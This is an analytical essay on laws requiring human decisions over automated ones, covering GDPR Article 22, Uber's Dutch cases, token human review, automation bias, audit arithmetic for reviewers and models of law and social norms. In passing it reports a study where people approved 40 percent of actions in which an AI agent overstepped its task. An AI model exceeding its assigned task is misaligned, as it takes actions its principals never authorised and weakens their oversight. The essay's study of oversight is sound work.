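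Lawmakers may weaken a law's message by using AI to write it. In a survey and two experiments reported in Avery's *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (2025), people granted a court ruling or statute less moral authority the more AI had contributed to it. A ban on AI managers, for example, might lose moral authority if the public learned that a chatbot had drafted it.

### Who has heard of the European right

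European legislators cannot make sure that people know the law, as Huang could with his participants. In March 2019, ten months after the GDPR took effect, interviewers asked 27,524 people about six of the rights it guarantees. According to Eurobarometer's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), 41 percent had heard of the right to "have a say when decisions are automated", the least known of the six, while 65 percent had heard of the right to access their data.

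Even the 41 percent who said they had heard of the right may be an overestimate. In the same survey, 8 percent said they had exercised it, which would be more than 30 million people across the EU. Courts and regulators had seen very few cases by then. Some of the 8 percent may have asked a bank to reconsider a loan without going to court, but many were probably thinking of some other dispute involving a computer. Those people may also have been mistaken about having heard of the right.

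People who had heard of the right to have a say in automated decisions might not have learned that such decisions are generally prohibited. The interviewers gave the example of an algorithm that decides whether to grant a loan, and a right to have a say in that decision sounds like a chance to comment on it. A manager who knew only this description of the rule could conclude that using the software is normal as long as she listens to complaints. Her conclusion would be closer to Britain's new law than to Article 22, which the EU's Court of Justice later interpreted as a prohibition.

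Low awareness makes coordination especially hard, because each manager has to believe that other managers know the rule too. If 41 percent of managers had heard of it, independently of one another, the chance that any two both had would be about 17 percent (0.41 × 0.41). The chance is probably higher within a profession or country where people follow the same news. Awareness of the GDPR as a whole ranged from 90 percent in Sweden to 44 percent in France, where the rule on automated decisions began.

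These figures are more than seven years old. Since then, Uber's fine and the debate over the Digital Omnibus have given Europeans more chances to hear about automated decisions, and far more of them now use AI. But people can use a chatbot every day without learning about Article 22, so awareness of the right may not have risen with AI use.

### Lawyers, compliance staff and software buyers

Public awareness of the rule may not matter much. A company with 5,000 employees may have 300 managers, but only a few people choose its personnel software and decide which steps need human approval. They probably include a lawyer and a data protection officer, a post the GDPR requires many organisations to fill. An organisation usually has to assess the risks in writing before it uses software to make significant decisions about people on a large scale, and whoever writes that assessment will almost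 certainly have read Article 22.

A software company could spread the rule even further. If it sells to 2,000 employers and adds a compulsory approval step for those in Europe, managers at all the European firms will have to approve dismissals, whether or not they know why the step exists. The company might keep the step for American customers too, because maintaining one version is cheaper than maintaining two.

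These specialists also belong to a profession, unlike most employers, so a data protection officer who approved a fully automated dismissal system might lose her colleagues' respect even if no regulator noticed. A rule reserving decisions for humans could therefore create a social norm among a few thousand specialists while most managers remained unaware of it.

But the message may change as it passes from specialists to managers. In 1992, the sociologist Lauren Edelman and two colleagues found that American personnel and legal journals had greatly exaggerated the risk of lawsuits over wrongful dismissal. Compliance staff could likewise overstate how strict Article 22 is, which would make managers more cautious, but out of fear of a lawsuit. A manager who hears only that "legal needs a human in the loop" learns about a company procedure and has no reason to conclude that other managers disapprove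 of leaving dismissals to software.

Employers may tell workers even less. In the 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 49 percent of workers said their employer had told them about its use of digital technologies to manage workplace activities, and only 18 percent said they had received a detailed explanation.

Compliance by specialists is also weak evidence of an expressive effect, because their job is to reduce legal risk. Britain offers a better test, because since February 2026 its data protection officers have often been able to approve automated decisions that they previously had to stop. If an officer still insists that a manager decide each dismissal, and neither employment law nor her company's contracts require it, she may be following a norm that has persisted after the rule behind it was relaxed.

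### The study that is missing

No published study appears to measure whether Article 22, the EU's AI Act or any sign-off rule has changed norms about delegation or how often organisations automate decisions. The closest experiments are Lane and colleagues' on legal limits and Huang's on the driverless car, but neither tested a law that reserves a decision for a human or observed anyone deciding whether to delegate.

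Article 22 would have been hard to study even if researchers had tried. It took effect across the EU on the same day in 2018 and replaced a similar rule, so there was no obvious group of European companies to compare with those it covered. Companies also have little reason to reveal how many decisions they automate, especially if some are unlawful.

The British reform makes a comparison possible, because EU countries kept the old rule. Organisations on both sides have to tell people about significant decisions that software makes alone, often in privacy notices on their websites, and internet archives keep old copies of many of these. Researchers could therefore reconstruct what companies disclosed before 5 February 2026. Suppose the share of British companies disclosing such decisions rose from 20 percent in January to 32 percent in July, while the share in a group of EU countries rose from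 19 to 25 percent. Better software would probably have encouraged automation in both places, so the estimated effect of the reform is the difference between the two increases:

(32 − 20) − (25 − 19) = 6 percentage points.

With separate random samples, the researchers would need about 1,600 companies from each side at each date to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. They would probably need fewer if they followed the same companies over time. They should also end the main comparison in July, because the Dutch authority announced its fine on Uber in August. The fine gave EU companies a new reason to automate less, which would make the British reform look more influential than it was.

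Privacy notices are a seriously flawed measure of automation. Before the reform, a British company that disclosed an automated decision without a valid exception was admitting to breaking the law. Now it can often disclose the same decision safely, so disclosures could rise even if automation did not. The researchers would need to check the notices against software companies' records of whether anyone opened a case before approving the result, and how long they spent on it.

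An effect of 6 points would still include the effects of both the reform's message and its new legal permission. To separate the two, the researchers could look at decisions for which the law barely changed, such as those based on health records. If British companies began automating more of these too, the new permission could not easily explain it. The companies might have concluded that automation had become acceptable in general, but they might instead have bought software for the newly permitted decisions and then used it for everything.

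Researchers can no longer survey British managers before the reform, and managers' recollections of what they thought in January would be unreliable. Researchers could still survey managers in California before SB 947 takes effect, along with a comparison group in a state without such a law. They could ask managers what their peers think of automated dismissals and how many of those peers use them, then repeat the questions six and eighteen months after the act takes effect to see whether any change lasts.

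The researchers could also send a one-page summary of the act, including its $500 penalty, to a randomly chosen half of the Californian managers. The other half would receive a page about something unrelated, such as password security. If employers agreed to share their software records, the researchers could compare each group's beliefs with its actions. If the summary led managers to expect more disapproval from their peers, but they kept approving dismissals as quickly as before, the law would have shifted the perceived norm without changing who judges the worker's case.

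## When the human becomes a formality

A company that wants software to keep choosing whom to dismiss can respond to a ban on solely automated decisions by paying someone to approve the software's choices. If that person never really assesses a case, or has no power to change the outcome, the review is a token one and the decision is still automated in practice.

Token review could also change what people expect of one another, so the full objection to human-decision rules has four steps:

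1. An organisation meets the rule by adding a reviewer.
2. The reviewer usually follows the software.
3. The organisation tells the public that a human makes its decisions.
4. People come to expect a human signature, and stop asking whether the human judged the case.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, bills and other documents on the subject. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks that restrictions on solely automated decisions give organisations a reason to add superficial human review.

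He also found public bodies using their human reviewers as a defence. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informed decisions about support for job seekers. When the public objected, the service described it as only a second opinion that staff would review. Uber responded similarly to its Dutch fine. According to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), the company said it did not permanently deactivate accounts without human review.

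The Dutch regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, also said that a human should first have "reviewed" such decisions, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A manager who read only that remark could reasonably conclude that adding a reviewer is enough. Much of the public might agree, since even minimal human scrutiny satisfied most participants in the experiment by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues. But nobody appears to have tested whether laws like Article 22 lead people to accept a human signature without real review, so the claim about public expectations is the most speculative part of the objection.

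### How often reviewers correct the software

Green concluded that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. They often defer to a system without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges depart from risk scores more often, but Green found they tend to do so in harmful ways. They frequently jail defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

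In a recent experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, so they were not approving everything, but they were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. The European Commission's summary of the study concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

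Other research is more favourable to human reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies of judges and risk tools, found no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. It reports that in the first randomised trial in a real court, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and the tool did not significantly change their error rates. Another study found that the influence of such recommendations declined over time. In a third study, of 62 judges, some outperformed the tool, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked.

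*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 law students on debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. Some worked alone, and the others had an AI assistant that indicated whether each legal requirement was met and quoted the relevant passages from the file. Those with the assistant were 6 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster, and they caught most of its mistakes.

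These students had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The judges in the other studies had the authority to reject a recommendation. An employee who approves dismissals may have none of these advantages. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who checked computer actions one at a time did worse than the students, approving 40 percent of the actions in which an AI agent overstepped its task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most research on oversight consists of either artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. The rates from these experiments are therefore a poor basis for predicting rates in a personnel department.

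A further difficulty is that reviewers have less reason to overrule software as it becomes more accurate. Suppose the software is right in 95 percent of cases and the reviewer, working alone, is right in 85 percent. If the question is yes or no and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 18.5 percent of cases, and the software will be right in 77 percent of those disagreements. A conscientious reviewer who knows this should let the software's answer stand unless she has a specific reason to doubt it. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) drew from this the radical conclusion that if people expect a system to outperform humans, the law should always treat its decisions as solely automated.

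That conclusion is too strong if the reviewer has information the software lacks. A manager who talks to a worker may learn that her output fell because the company gave her a broken scanner. The software could be better than the manager at analyzing output figures and still be wrong about the worker.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Before Uber closed the account of a driver whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, two employees on a specialised team had to agree, and internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's output. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's account of this procedure and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm.

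The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied exaggerated warnings about dismissal lawsuits, also studied a similar pattern in how employers responded to American civil rights law. The law forbade them to discriminate but left it unclear how they could prove their compliance. Many set up visible structures, such as grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, which did not always reduce discrimination. Edelman and her colleagues later studied federal court rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of compliance. Judges did this most when the plaintiffs had little power and when the court had to rule on something it could not observe directly.

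*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes proving from the outside that a human made a decision as almost impossible. A driver who claims that nobody really considered his case will find it no easier to prove that a human didn't make the decision.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the district court on this point. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The appeal court was not persuaded that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases where the team contacted a driver after a warning and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

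According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the appeal court found that Uber had broken Article 22 in three drivers' cases but not in that of a fourth, whom Uber had interviewed before closing his account. The interview made it plausible that a human had really intervened.

The ruling partly answers Edelman's worry, because the appeal court asked what the reviewers had done and was not satisfied with a description of their procedure. Uber's protocols already required reviewers to look beyond the software, so a written duty to consider other information proves little unless a company can show that its staff carried it out. But an interview can be a formality too, since a company could phone every driver and close the account regardless of what the driver said. If courts accept a phone call as proof of human judgement, Edelman's pattern will return at a slightly higher cost to companies.

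Companies have a second reason to want courts to accept that their human reviewers make the decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the appeal court for limiting the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone. A company that convinces a court that a human decided can therefore avoid explaining its software. Metikoš prefers the Austrian data protection authority's broader reading of the right from 2020, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes.

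After Uber lost, it answered the order to explain its software with more information about human review, according to ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases and owed €584,000 in penalties.

### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human protects the system and the people who built it and chose to use it.

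Green describes a case of this kind in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his face. The companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers deserved some of the blame, but they had not chosen the software.

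A moral crumple zone can look like a sign-off rule, because both attach one person's name to a decision. Jack Gillum, the engineer who lost his licence after the Hyatt Regency collapse, had the authority to examine the drawings and withhold his seal. A reviewer with a daily quota may have her name on every dismissal but be able to investigate only a few. A law that makes her answer for the result without giving her time and authority punishes the wrong person.

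A law that requires a human signature may make the person who signs more deferential to the software. If she approves the software's choice and it turns out badly, she can share the blame with the software, but if she overrules it and that turns out badly, the mistake is hers alone. The law may also weaken social pressure on the director who bought the software and decides how much to delegate to it, because the director has less reason to fear other people's disapproval once a subordinate has signed.

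### What the law could ask of reviewers

Defenders of human-decision rules can reply that token review was never lawful. According to Green, the European guidelines of 2018 say that oversight must be more than "just a token gesture", and Britain's data protection regulator has said that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human merely "rubber-stamped" it. He found no definition of meaningful oversight in any of the policies, but they suggested that a reviewer must

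- have the competence and authority to disagree with the software,
- understand how it reaches its results,
- weigh all the relevant information, and not only the software's output.

Green doubts that these standards help much. People with authority to overrule software often use that authority badly, explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers, and automation bias persists after training. Worledge and colleagues give some reason for more optimism about explanations. They accept that a general account of a system's reasoning can make people too trusting, so they designed their assistant to point to evidence in the file that reviewers could check. For a dismissal, the software could show the manager the worker's shift records and complaints, with the passages it relied on, instead of a paragraph explaining why the worker scored badly.

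Training overseers about automation bias would not be enough to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of this bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that a company could meet its oversight duties under the Act and still make a solely automated decision under the GDPR, because an overseer can know about the bias and still follow the system's recommendation.

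*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight mainly as a problem of organising work. It recommends that reviewers judge a case before they see the software's answer, give reasons whether or not they agree with it, and have a limited workload. Overruling the software should not harm their careers. Such requirements are easier to verify than whether a reviewer really thought about a case. They also make compliance more expensive, which gives companies a stronger reason to evade the rule or lobby against it.

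Time may be the hardest requirement to meet. Worledge and colleagues report that court staff in Los Angeles have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a debt case. Their research assistants took 14 minutes. If a reviewer has one minute per case, a 14-minute investigation uses up the time for 14 cases, and a manager who counts completed cases will see her most careful employee as the slowest.

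### Four hundred cases a day

According to Green, European and British regulators warn organisations that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. The public could apply the same test if organisations had to publish how often reviewers overrule the software.

Suppose a reviewer checks 400 decisions a day, spends 60 seconds on each and reverses 1 percent of them. She works for six hours and 40 minutes and reverses four decisions. The table shows three situations that would produce these figures.

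| Situation | Software's wrong decisions | Wrong decisions reversed | Right decisions reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewer | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 40 | 4 | 0 | 36 |
| Good software, reviewer who reverses four cases at random | 4 | About 0 | About 4 | About 8 |

If *e* is the share of cases the software gets wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions the reviewer reverses and *f* the share of right decisions she reverses, the reversal rate is

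*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a reviewer reverses 1 percent of the software's decisions. The software might be wrong in 1 percent of cases and the reviewer catches every mistake, or it might be wrong in 10 percent and she catches a tenth of them. An observer therefore cannot tell good software from token review by the reversal rate alone.

A company that sets a quota of reversals to satisfy a regulator might end up with a reviewer who reverses cases at random. A high reversal rate would therefore not prove much. In the Italian and German experiment, the professionals departed from the AI's advice in 45 percent of cases, but they were no more likely to reject biased advice than fair advice.

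Average review time is also hard to interpret. A reviewer who averages 60 seconds per case may be spending a minute on everything, which would be token review. But she could also be spending 20 seconds on each of 380 straightforward cases and almost 14 minutes on each of the other 20, which might be sensible if she can tell which cases are difficult. A regulator would need to see how her time varied between cases and which documents she opened.

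The company would learn more by auditing the decisions she approved. It could pick 60 at random and have someone else judge them without seeing the software's answers. With the poor software and inattentive reviewer, about 9 percent of approved decisions are wrong, so the chance of finding no mistakes among 60 would be about one in 300. At 14 minutes per case, the audit would take 14 hours. To detect a reviewer who reverses cases at random, the company would also need to audit her reversals, almost all of which would be mistakes.

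Worledge and colleagues did a similar audit of court decisions. In one of their samples, the Los Angeles court had rejected none of the 92 requests for judgment, but they found that six had major defects that should have led to rejection. The court's review may have been a token one even though it involved no AI, since putting a human in charge doesn't ensure that the human has time to judge.

The company could also plant 20 files with deliberately wrong software recommendations, and stop any resulting decisions before they took effect. The careful reviewer should catch nearly all of them, the inattentive one about two and the random one probably none. But these methods need a reasonably clear right answer. Auditors can more easily agree on whether a debt is too old to collect than on whether a worker deserves to lose her job. For dismissals, the company would have to measure how often auditors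 disagree with one another before it blamed the reviewer for disagreeing with them.

Article 22 does not require organisations to publish these figures. A legislature that wanted to discourage token review could require organisations to publish both the audit results and the reversal rate. Managers would then learn how carefully their competitors judge cases, which they cannot learn from a statement that a human is involved.

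### Can a hollow rule keep a norm alive?

A rule that organisations satisfy with token review may still be worth keeping if courts can later give it content. The history of Article 22 supports this. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), which dates from 2019 but was posted later, said that Article 22 would plausibly see little use, like its 1995 predecessor. The Amsterdam appeal ruling, the SCHUFA judgment and the fine on Uber all came later. Courts and regulators could act because legislators had left the rule in place through decades of neglect.

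Uber's own claims helped the drivers in Amsterdam. A company that insists its employees judge every case gives a court a claim to check, and may look worse if it exaggerated. A company that pretends to follow a rule requiring human decisions also concedes that people are right to expect them.

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that the EU uses the language of rights as cover for managing risk and keeping its institutions stable. They may be right about the EU's motives, but the drivers could still rely on the text of the law.

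Waiting for courts has drawbacks, however. Most people who lose a job or a loan do not have a union and lawyers to challenge the decision. A rule with little practical effect may also lose its supporters. Green reports that the loophole for rubber-stamping was so obvious that some regulators working on new legislation, including Canada's privacy commissioner, stopped calling for restrictions like Article 22.

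Britain's new statute lets ministers clarify the rule more quickly by defining meaningful human involvement in regulations. They could require that reviewers have enough time and access to evidence, or they could accept a quick approval, which would allow token review. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that the new framework is ambiguous and encourages organisations to add token reviewers.

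Social norms are less durable than statutes. A court can revive a neglected article by applying it, but a manager who has watched her colleagues approve dismissals unread for ten years will have learned that they expect only a signature. A rule followed only in form could therefore preserve a worker's legal claim while the norm among managers fades. A later ruling might help rebuild that norm, particularly if other managers heard about it, but it would have to overcome ten years of contrary experience.

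Researchers could test whether this has begun to happen by asking managers how their peers would judge three colleagues. The first lets software dismiss a worker, the second spends ten seconds on the software's dismissal letter before signing it, and the third talks to the worker and reads her file before deciding. If managers expect their peers to approve of the quick signature nearly as much as of the careful decision, the norm now requires only that a human be involved. If they expect their peers to disapprove of it almost as much as of the dismissal by software, the norm still requires a human to judge the case, even in companies where reviewers rarely do.

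## Whether the norm is worth having, and what happens when people reject it

In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. People went back to choosing where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. The legal scholar Aziz Huq mentions Flint in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) as one sign of public unease about machines. A norm against delegating to AI could do similar damage elsewhere, even if every human involved took the work seriously.

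### A right to a better machine

Huq writes about decisions in which the state grants someone a benefit or uses coercion, such as welfare claims and bail. He concludes that nothing justifies a general right to have a human make them. He acknowledges that software can be unreliable. One of his examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it.

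Huq thinks such stories mislead, because a reviewer who corrects some mistakes also makes new ones. Suppose software refuses 2,000 housing claims, 200 of them wrongly, and 30 percent of claimants appeal, whether their refusal was right or wrong. The reviewer reverses 80 percent of the wrong refusals she sees and 10 percent of the right ones. She corrects 48 wrong refusals but grants 54 claims that she should have refused, so the number of mistakes rises from 200 to 206. The people who appeal may also be the wealthiest and most confident. Huq imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved in *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, an essay for the magazine Psyche.

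That arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the software wrongly refuses a family, they may lose their home, while a wrongly granted claim costs public money. Huq would reply that the money could have gone to someone needier. Anyone who thinks the first mistake is much worse should welcome the reviewer, even though she slightly increases the total number of mistakes. The same is true of dismissals if it is worse to fire a good worker than to keep a bad one.

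Huq gives evidence that people with the power to overrule a formula often use it badly. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. When probation officers overrode a tool's predictions of reoffending, the predictions became less accurate. But in more recent research, some judges did better than their tools.

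He also questions whether people treat one another with more dignity than machines do. An official who assesses a stranger in two minutes may dislike her, and the stranger has to listen to a powerful person discuss her failings. Some users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. A worker whose manager hates him might reasonably prefer to be assessed by software.

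Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. The software would have to meet common standards of performance, avoid flawed training data and respect due process, privacy and equality. He prefers fixing the whole system because an official who corrects Taylor's record leaves the fault in place for the next applicant. Under this approach, a dismissed worker could insist on properly tested software, but not on having her manager judge her case.

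Huq would still keep machines out of some decisions. He says nobody should use a machine to evaluate employees when there is no good measure of job performance. That would rule out much of the software used to decide dismissals, since an employer can count the parcels a worker scans but not how often she helps a new colleague. He would also exclude decisions with an ethical component, because he thought machines could not make them for the foreseeable future. AI systems can now discuss moral questions at length, so this technical limit is much less secure than it was in 2020, and someone who wants judges to be human needs a moral reason.

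### Better results with a doctor still in charge

Medicine provides some of the best evidence that AI can improve important decisions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI support, but the difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

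Radiologists still decided which women to call back, so the trial did not test the software alone. But the software influenced how many radiologists looked at each scan. A law that requires a doctor to make the final decision would allow this arrangement. A norm that good doctors don't rely on AI would have prevented it, and so would a rule that two humans must read every scan. People who want to reserve decisions for humans therefore need to say whether they object to AI making decisions or to AI helping with them.

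The norm is harder to defend when the human makes the result worse. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites research suggesting that algorithms can improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and that AI systems can make better diagnoses than many doctors. He adds that an organisation can often correct a faulty algorithm in ways it cannot correct a person. If software alone were wrong in 3 percent of cases and a human with the software in 5 percent, keeping the human would cause 200 extra mistakes in every 10,000 cases, and a defender of the norm would have to say what benefit justifies them.

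### People who sell human judgement

Some defenders of human judgement earn their living from it. Huq mentions a nurses' union that urged patients to demand human medical judgement, and a judge who, when California considered replacing money bail with a risk assessment tool, warned that technology could not replace judicial experience. Supporters of Illinois's therapy law openly said that it would protect jobs.

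This accusation will become easier to make as AI gets cheaper. If a program drafts a will for $5 and a lawyer charges $300 to approve it, the lawyer's fee is 98 percent of the price. A client who has never seen a lawyer find a mistake in such a will may conclude that the rule exists to generate fees. The client would then learn little from the rule about whether the public disapproves of automated wills.

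The nurses can have a financial interest and still be right about what is good for patients, and the companies that sell the software have a financial interest too. A profession could respond to suspicions of self-interest by publishing how often its members catch serious mistakes, and by letting cheaper but competent people do the checking. If it resisted both, the suspicion would be reasonable. California's SB 947 is less open to this suspicion because any human can corroborate a dismissal and no profession collects a fee.

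### What people would give up

Much of Huq's argument is about whether an individual has a *right* to a human decision, but a norm can be worth having without such a right. He rejects mercy as a basis for the right because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. A society can still want its officials and managers to be able to show mercy. For example, a manager might keep a driver whose deliveries were late all month because his wife was dying. An employer could program an exception for bereavement, and current AI systems could read the driver's letter and recommend leniency. The argument for a human decision therefore has to be that leniency means more from someone who could have been angry and chose not to be, rather than that machines can't notice the driver's circumstances. Some people will find this convincing, and others will think the driver mainly wants to keep his job.

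Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and might never be. They also object that automated decisions rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. This objection applies better to a credit score than to a system that can read a worker's whole personnel file. They concede that humans are often bad at reviewing an algorithm's output, so they offer little support for rules that require only human review.

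Another argument for the norm is that somebody should be answerable for a decision. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that when people delegate to a doctor or a lawyer, they can contest the advice and hold the adviser to account. With a language model, they may have no professional to blame and no legal recourse. But a legislature could fix part of this by making a director liable for whatever her software does, without requiring her to decide each case. Caputo says American law also requires government agencies to give their true reasons for a decision, not a plausible justification thought of afterwards. He thinks people could demand something similar of AI systems, and might eventually understand an AI's reasons better than an official's.

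Software can also partly provide the chance to be heard. In the experiments on robot judges, a hearing made both the human and the algorithm seem fairer. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener is a habit that today's children may not share. But he underestimates one benefit of a human listener. A manager who hears the same complaint from six workers can tell the director that the targets are impossible. Caputo makes a similar point about public consultation, in which the people affected supply local knowledge that an agency lacks. An AI system could also pass on the complaints, but only if somebody had set it up to question the targets as well as apply them.

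The remaining argument concerns the combined effect of many delegations. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on one algorithm and society can end up worse off even though each organisation decides more accurately. Suppose a good applicant applies to five employers. If each has its own recruiter who wrongly rejects 20 percent of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is about one in 3,000. If all five use the same software, which wrongly rejects only 10 percent, the chance rises to one in ten, even though each employer has halved its error rate.

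Human recruiters share prejudices, so their mistakes are not fully independent, and five different programs might provide the same variety more cheaply. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose influence as institutions stop needing them, and using different programs would not address that. A government that needs thousands of clerks, judges and soldiers to carry out its decisions has to keep at least some of them willing. No single handover to AI removes that check, but many together could, and each may look sensible to the office that makes it.

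This seems the best reason for a norm, because better software does not weaken it. Huq accepts a version of it. He says a human role in drone strikes might be justified if it kept their number from rising rapidly, and that human discretion can limit lawmakers' power and let the law develop. He doubts only that an individual right is the proper tool. The argument is also the most speculative, since nobody has shown how many decisions people must keep to preserve their influence. It gives a legislature a reason to reserve some decisions but doesn't identify which ones.

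### Laws that run ahead of the norm

People who disagree about these arguments will respond differently to the same law. A manager who thinks the software is fairer than she is will see a rule requiring human decisions as a source of mistakes. Her view may become more common. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may in time demand AI ones. Better software would also increase *d*, the cost advantage that makes firms delegate regardless of what their rivals do.

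*Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) models what happens when a law conflicts with a norm. One of its examples is duelling, which Louis XIII banned in France in 1626. He and his successor, Louis XIV, executed officers who took part, yet French officers fought about 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, and more than 4,000 people died. The authorities saw few of these duels and had to rely on reports from participants and witnesses.

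In the model, each person chooses how much to engage in some behaviour, which here could be the share of a dismissal decision that a manager leaves to software. She wants to be close to her own preferred level and to that of the partner she works with, and would rather others did less of it. Anyone caught above the legal maximum pays a fine and has to come down to it. The authorities detect some breaches themselves but otherwise depend on reports from partners, who can report a breach only if they obey the law.

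In the basic version, law-abiding partners always report. If the authorities detect a share η of breaches themselves and a share *s* of people obey, the chance that a lawbreaker gets caught is

η + (1 − η)*s*.

Suppose η is 5 percent and the fine is €10,000. If 90 percent of people obey, a lawbreaker has a 90.5 percent chance of getting caught and an expected fine of €9,050. If only 20 percent obey, the chance falls to 24 percent and the expected fine to €2,400. The same law can therefore be widely obeyed in one place and widely broken in another.

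In this model, a stricter limit usually increases the number of lawbreakers, because some people who would have obeyed the old limit don't obey the new one. This also leaves fewer people who can report a breach. Higher fines reduce the number of lawbreakers, but those who remain break the law by more, since they are the most committed and expect to deal with others like themselves.

Acemoglu and Jackson then model newcomers who work with people whose habits formed under an older law. To simplify, suppose that people care only about matching their colleagues and avoiding fines, and that the loss from a mismatch is the square of the gap in percentage points. Experienced managers leave 60 percent of each dismissal decision to software, and the legislature suddenly sets a limit of 20 percent. A newcomer who obeys is 40 points away from her experienced colleague, a loss of 1,600. She breaks the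 law and copies him instead, because she then faces only the expected fine for breaches that the authorities find themselves, say 100 on the same scale. He won't report her, because he would then suffer the mismatch too.

If the legislature instead lowers the limit by 5 points at a time, the newcomer loses 25 by obeying, which is less than 100, so she obeys. The next newcomers find their colleagues at 55 percent and face another 5-point step. After eight steps everyone is at 20 percent and nobody has broken the law. Acemoglu and Jackson prove a contrast of this kind for cases where official enforcement is weak, people care a lot about matching others and newcomers look only to their predecessors. In a later summary, they give smoking as a real example. Governments banned it first in places such as restaurants and cinemas and then in offices, and attitudes changed along the way.

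The model is less encouraging for rules about AI, because better software could raise the level of delegation people prefer. Even if the law stayed the same, a limit close to the norm in 2026 might be far below it in 2030, and would then be equivalent to an abrupt ban.

An unpopular rule can also weaken other rules. In an extension of the model with two laws, anyone who breaks one law cannot report breaches of the other. More people obey the first law if the second is close to it in strictness, but if the second is far too strict, so many people break it that few are left to report breaches of either. If a state required a person to decide every dismissal, shift change and holiday request, most managers would probably leave the holiday requests to software. A manager who then found that a colleague had let software fire someone would hesitate to call the Labor Commissioner, who might ask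 to see her own records.

The model leaves out victims who complain. The case against Uber began with drivers who knew they had lost their income and had no unlawful conduct of their own to hide. So the model applies best where the people affected can't tell that software made the decision, which is often true of loans, job applications and dismissals. The model is also theoretical, and duelling and smoking are only illustrations of it.

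### Officials who look away

Reports are useless if officials won't act on them. In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), the legal scholar Dan Kahan considers police, prosecutors, judges and jurors who have to enforce a law that condemns something more severely than they do. They feel a duty to enforce it but are reluctant to punish people too harshly. Duty usually prevails if the law is only slightly sterner than they are, but if it is much sterner, many find a reason to drop the case.

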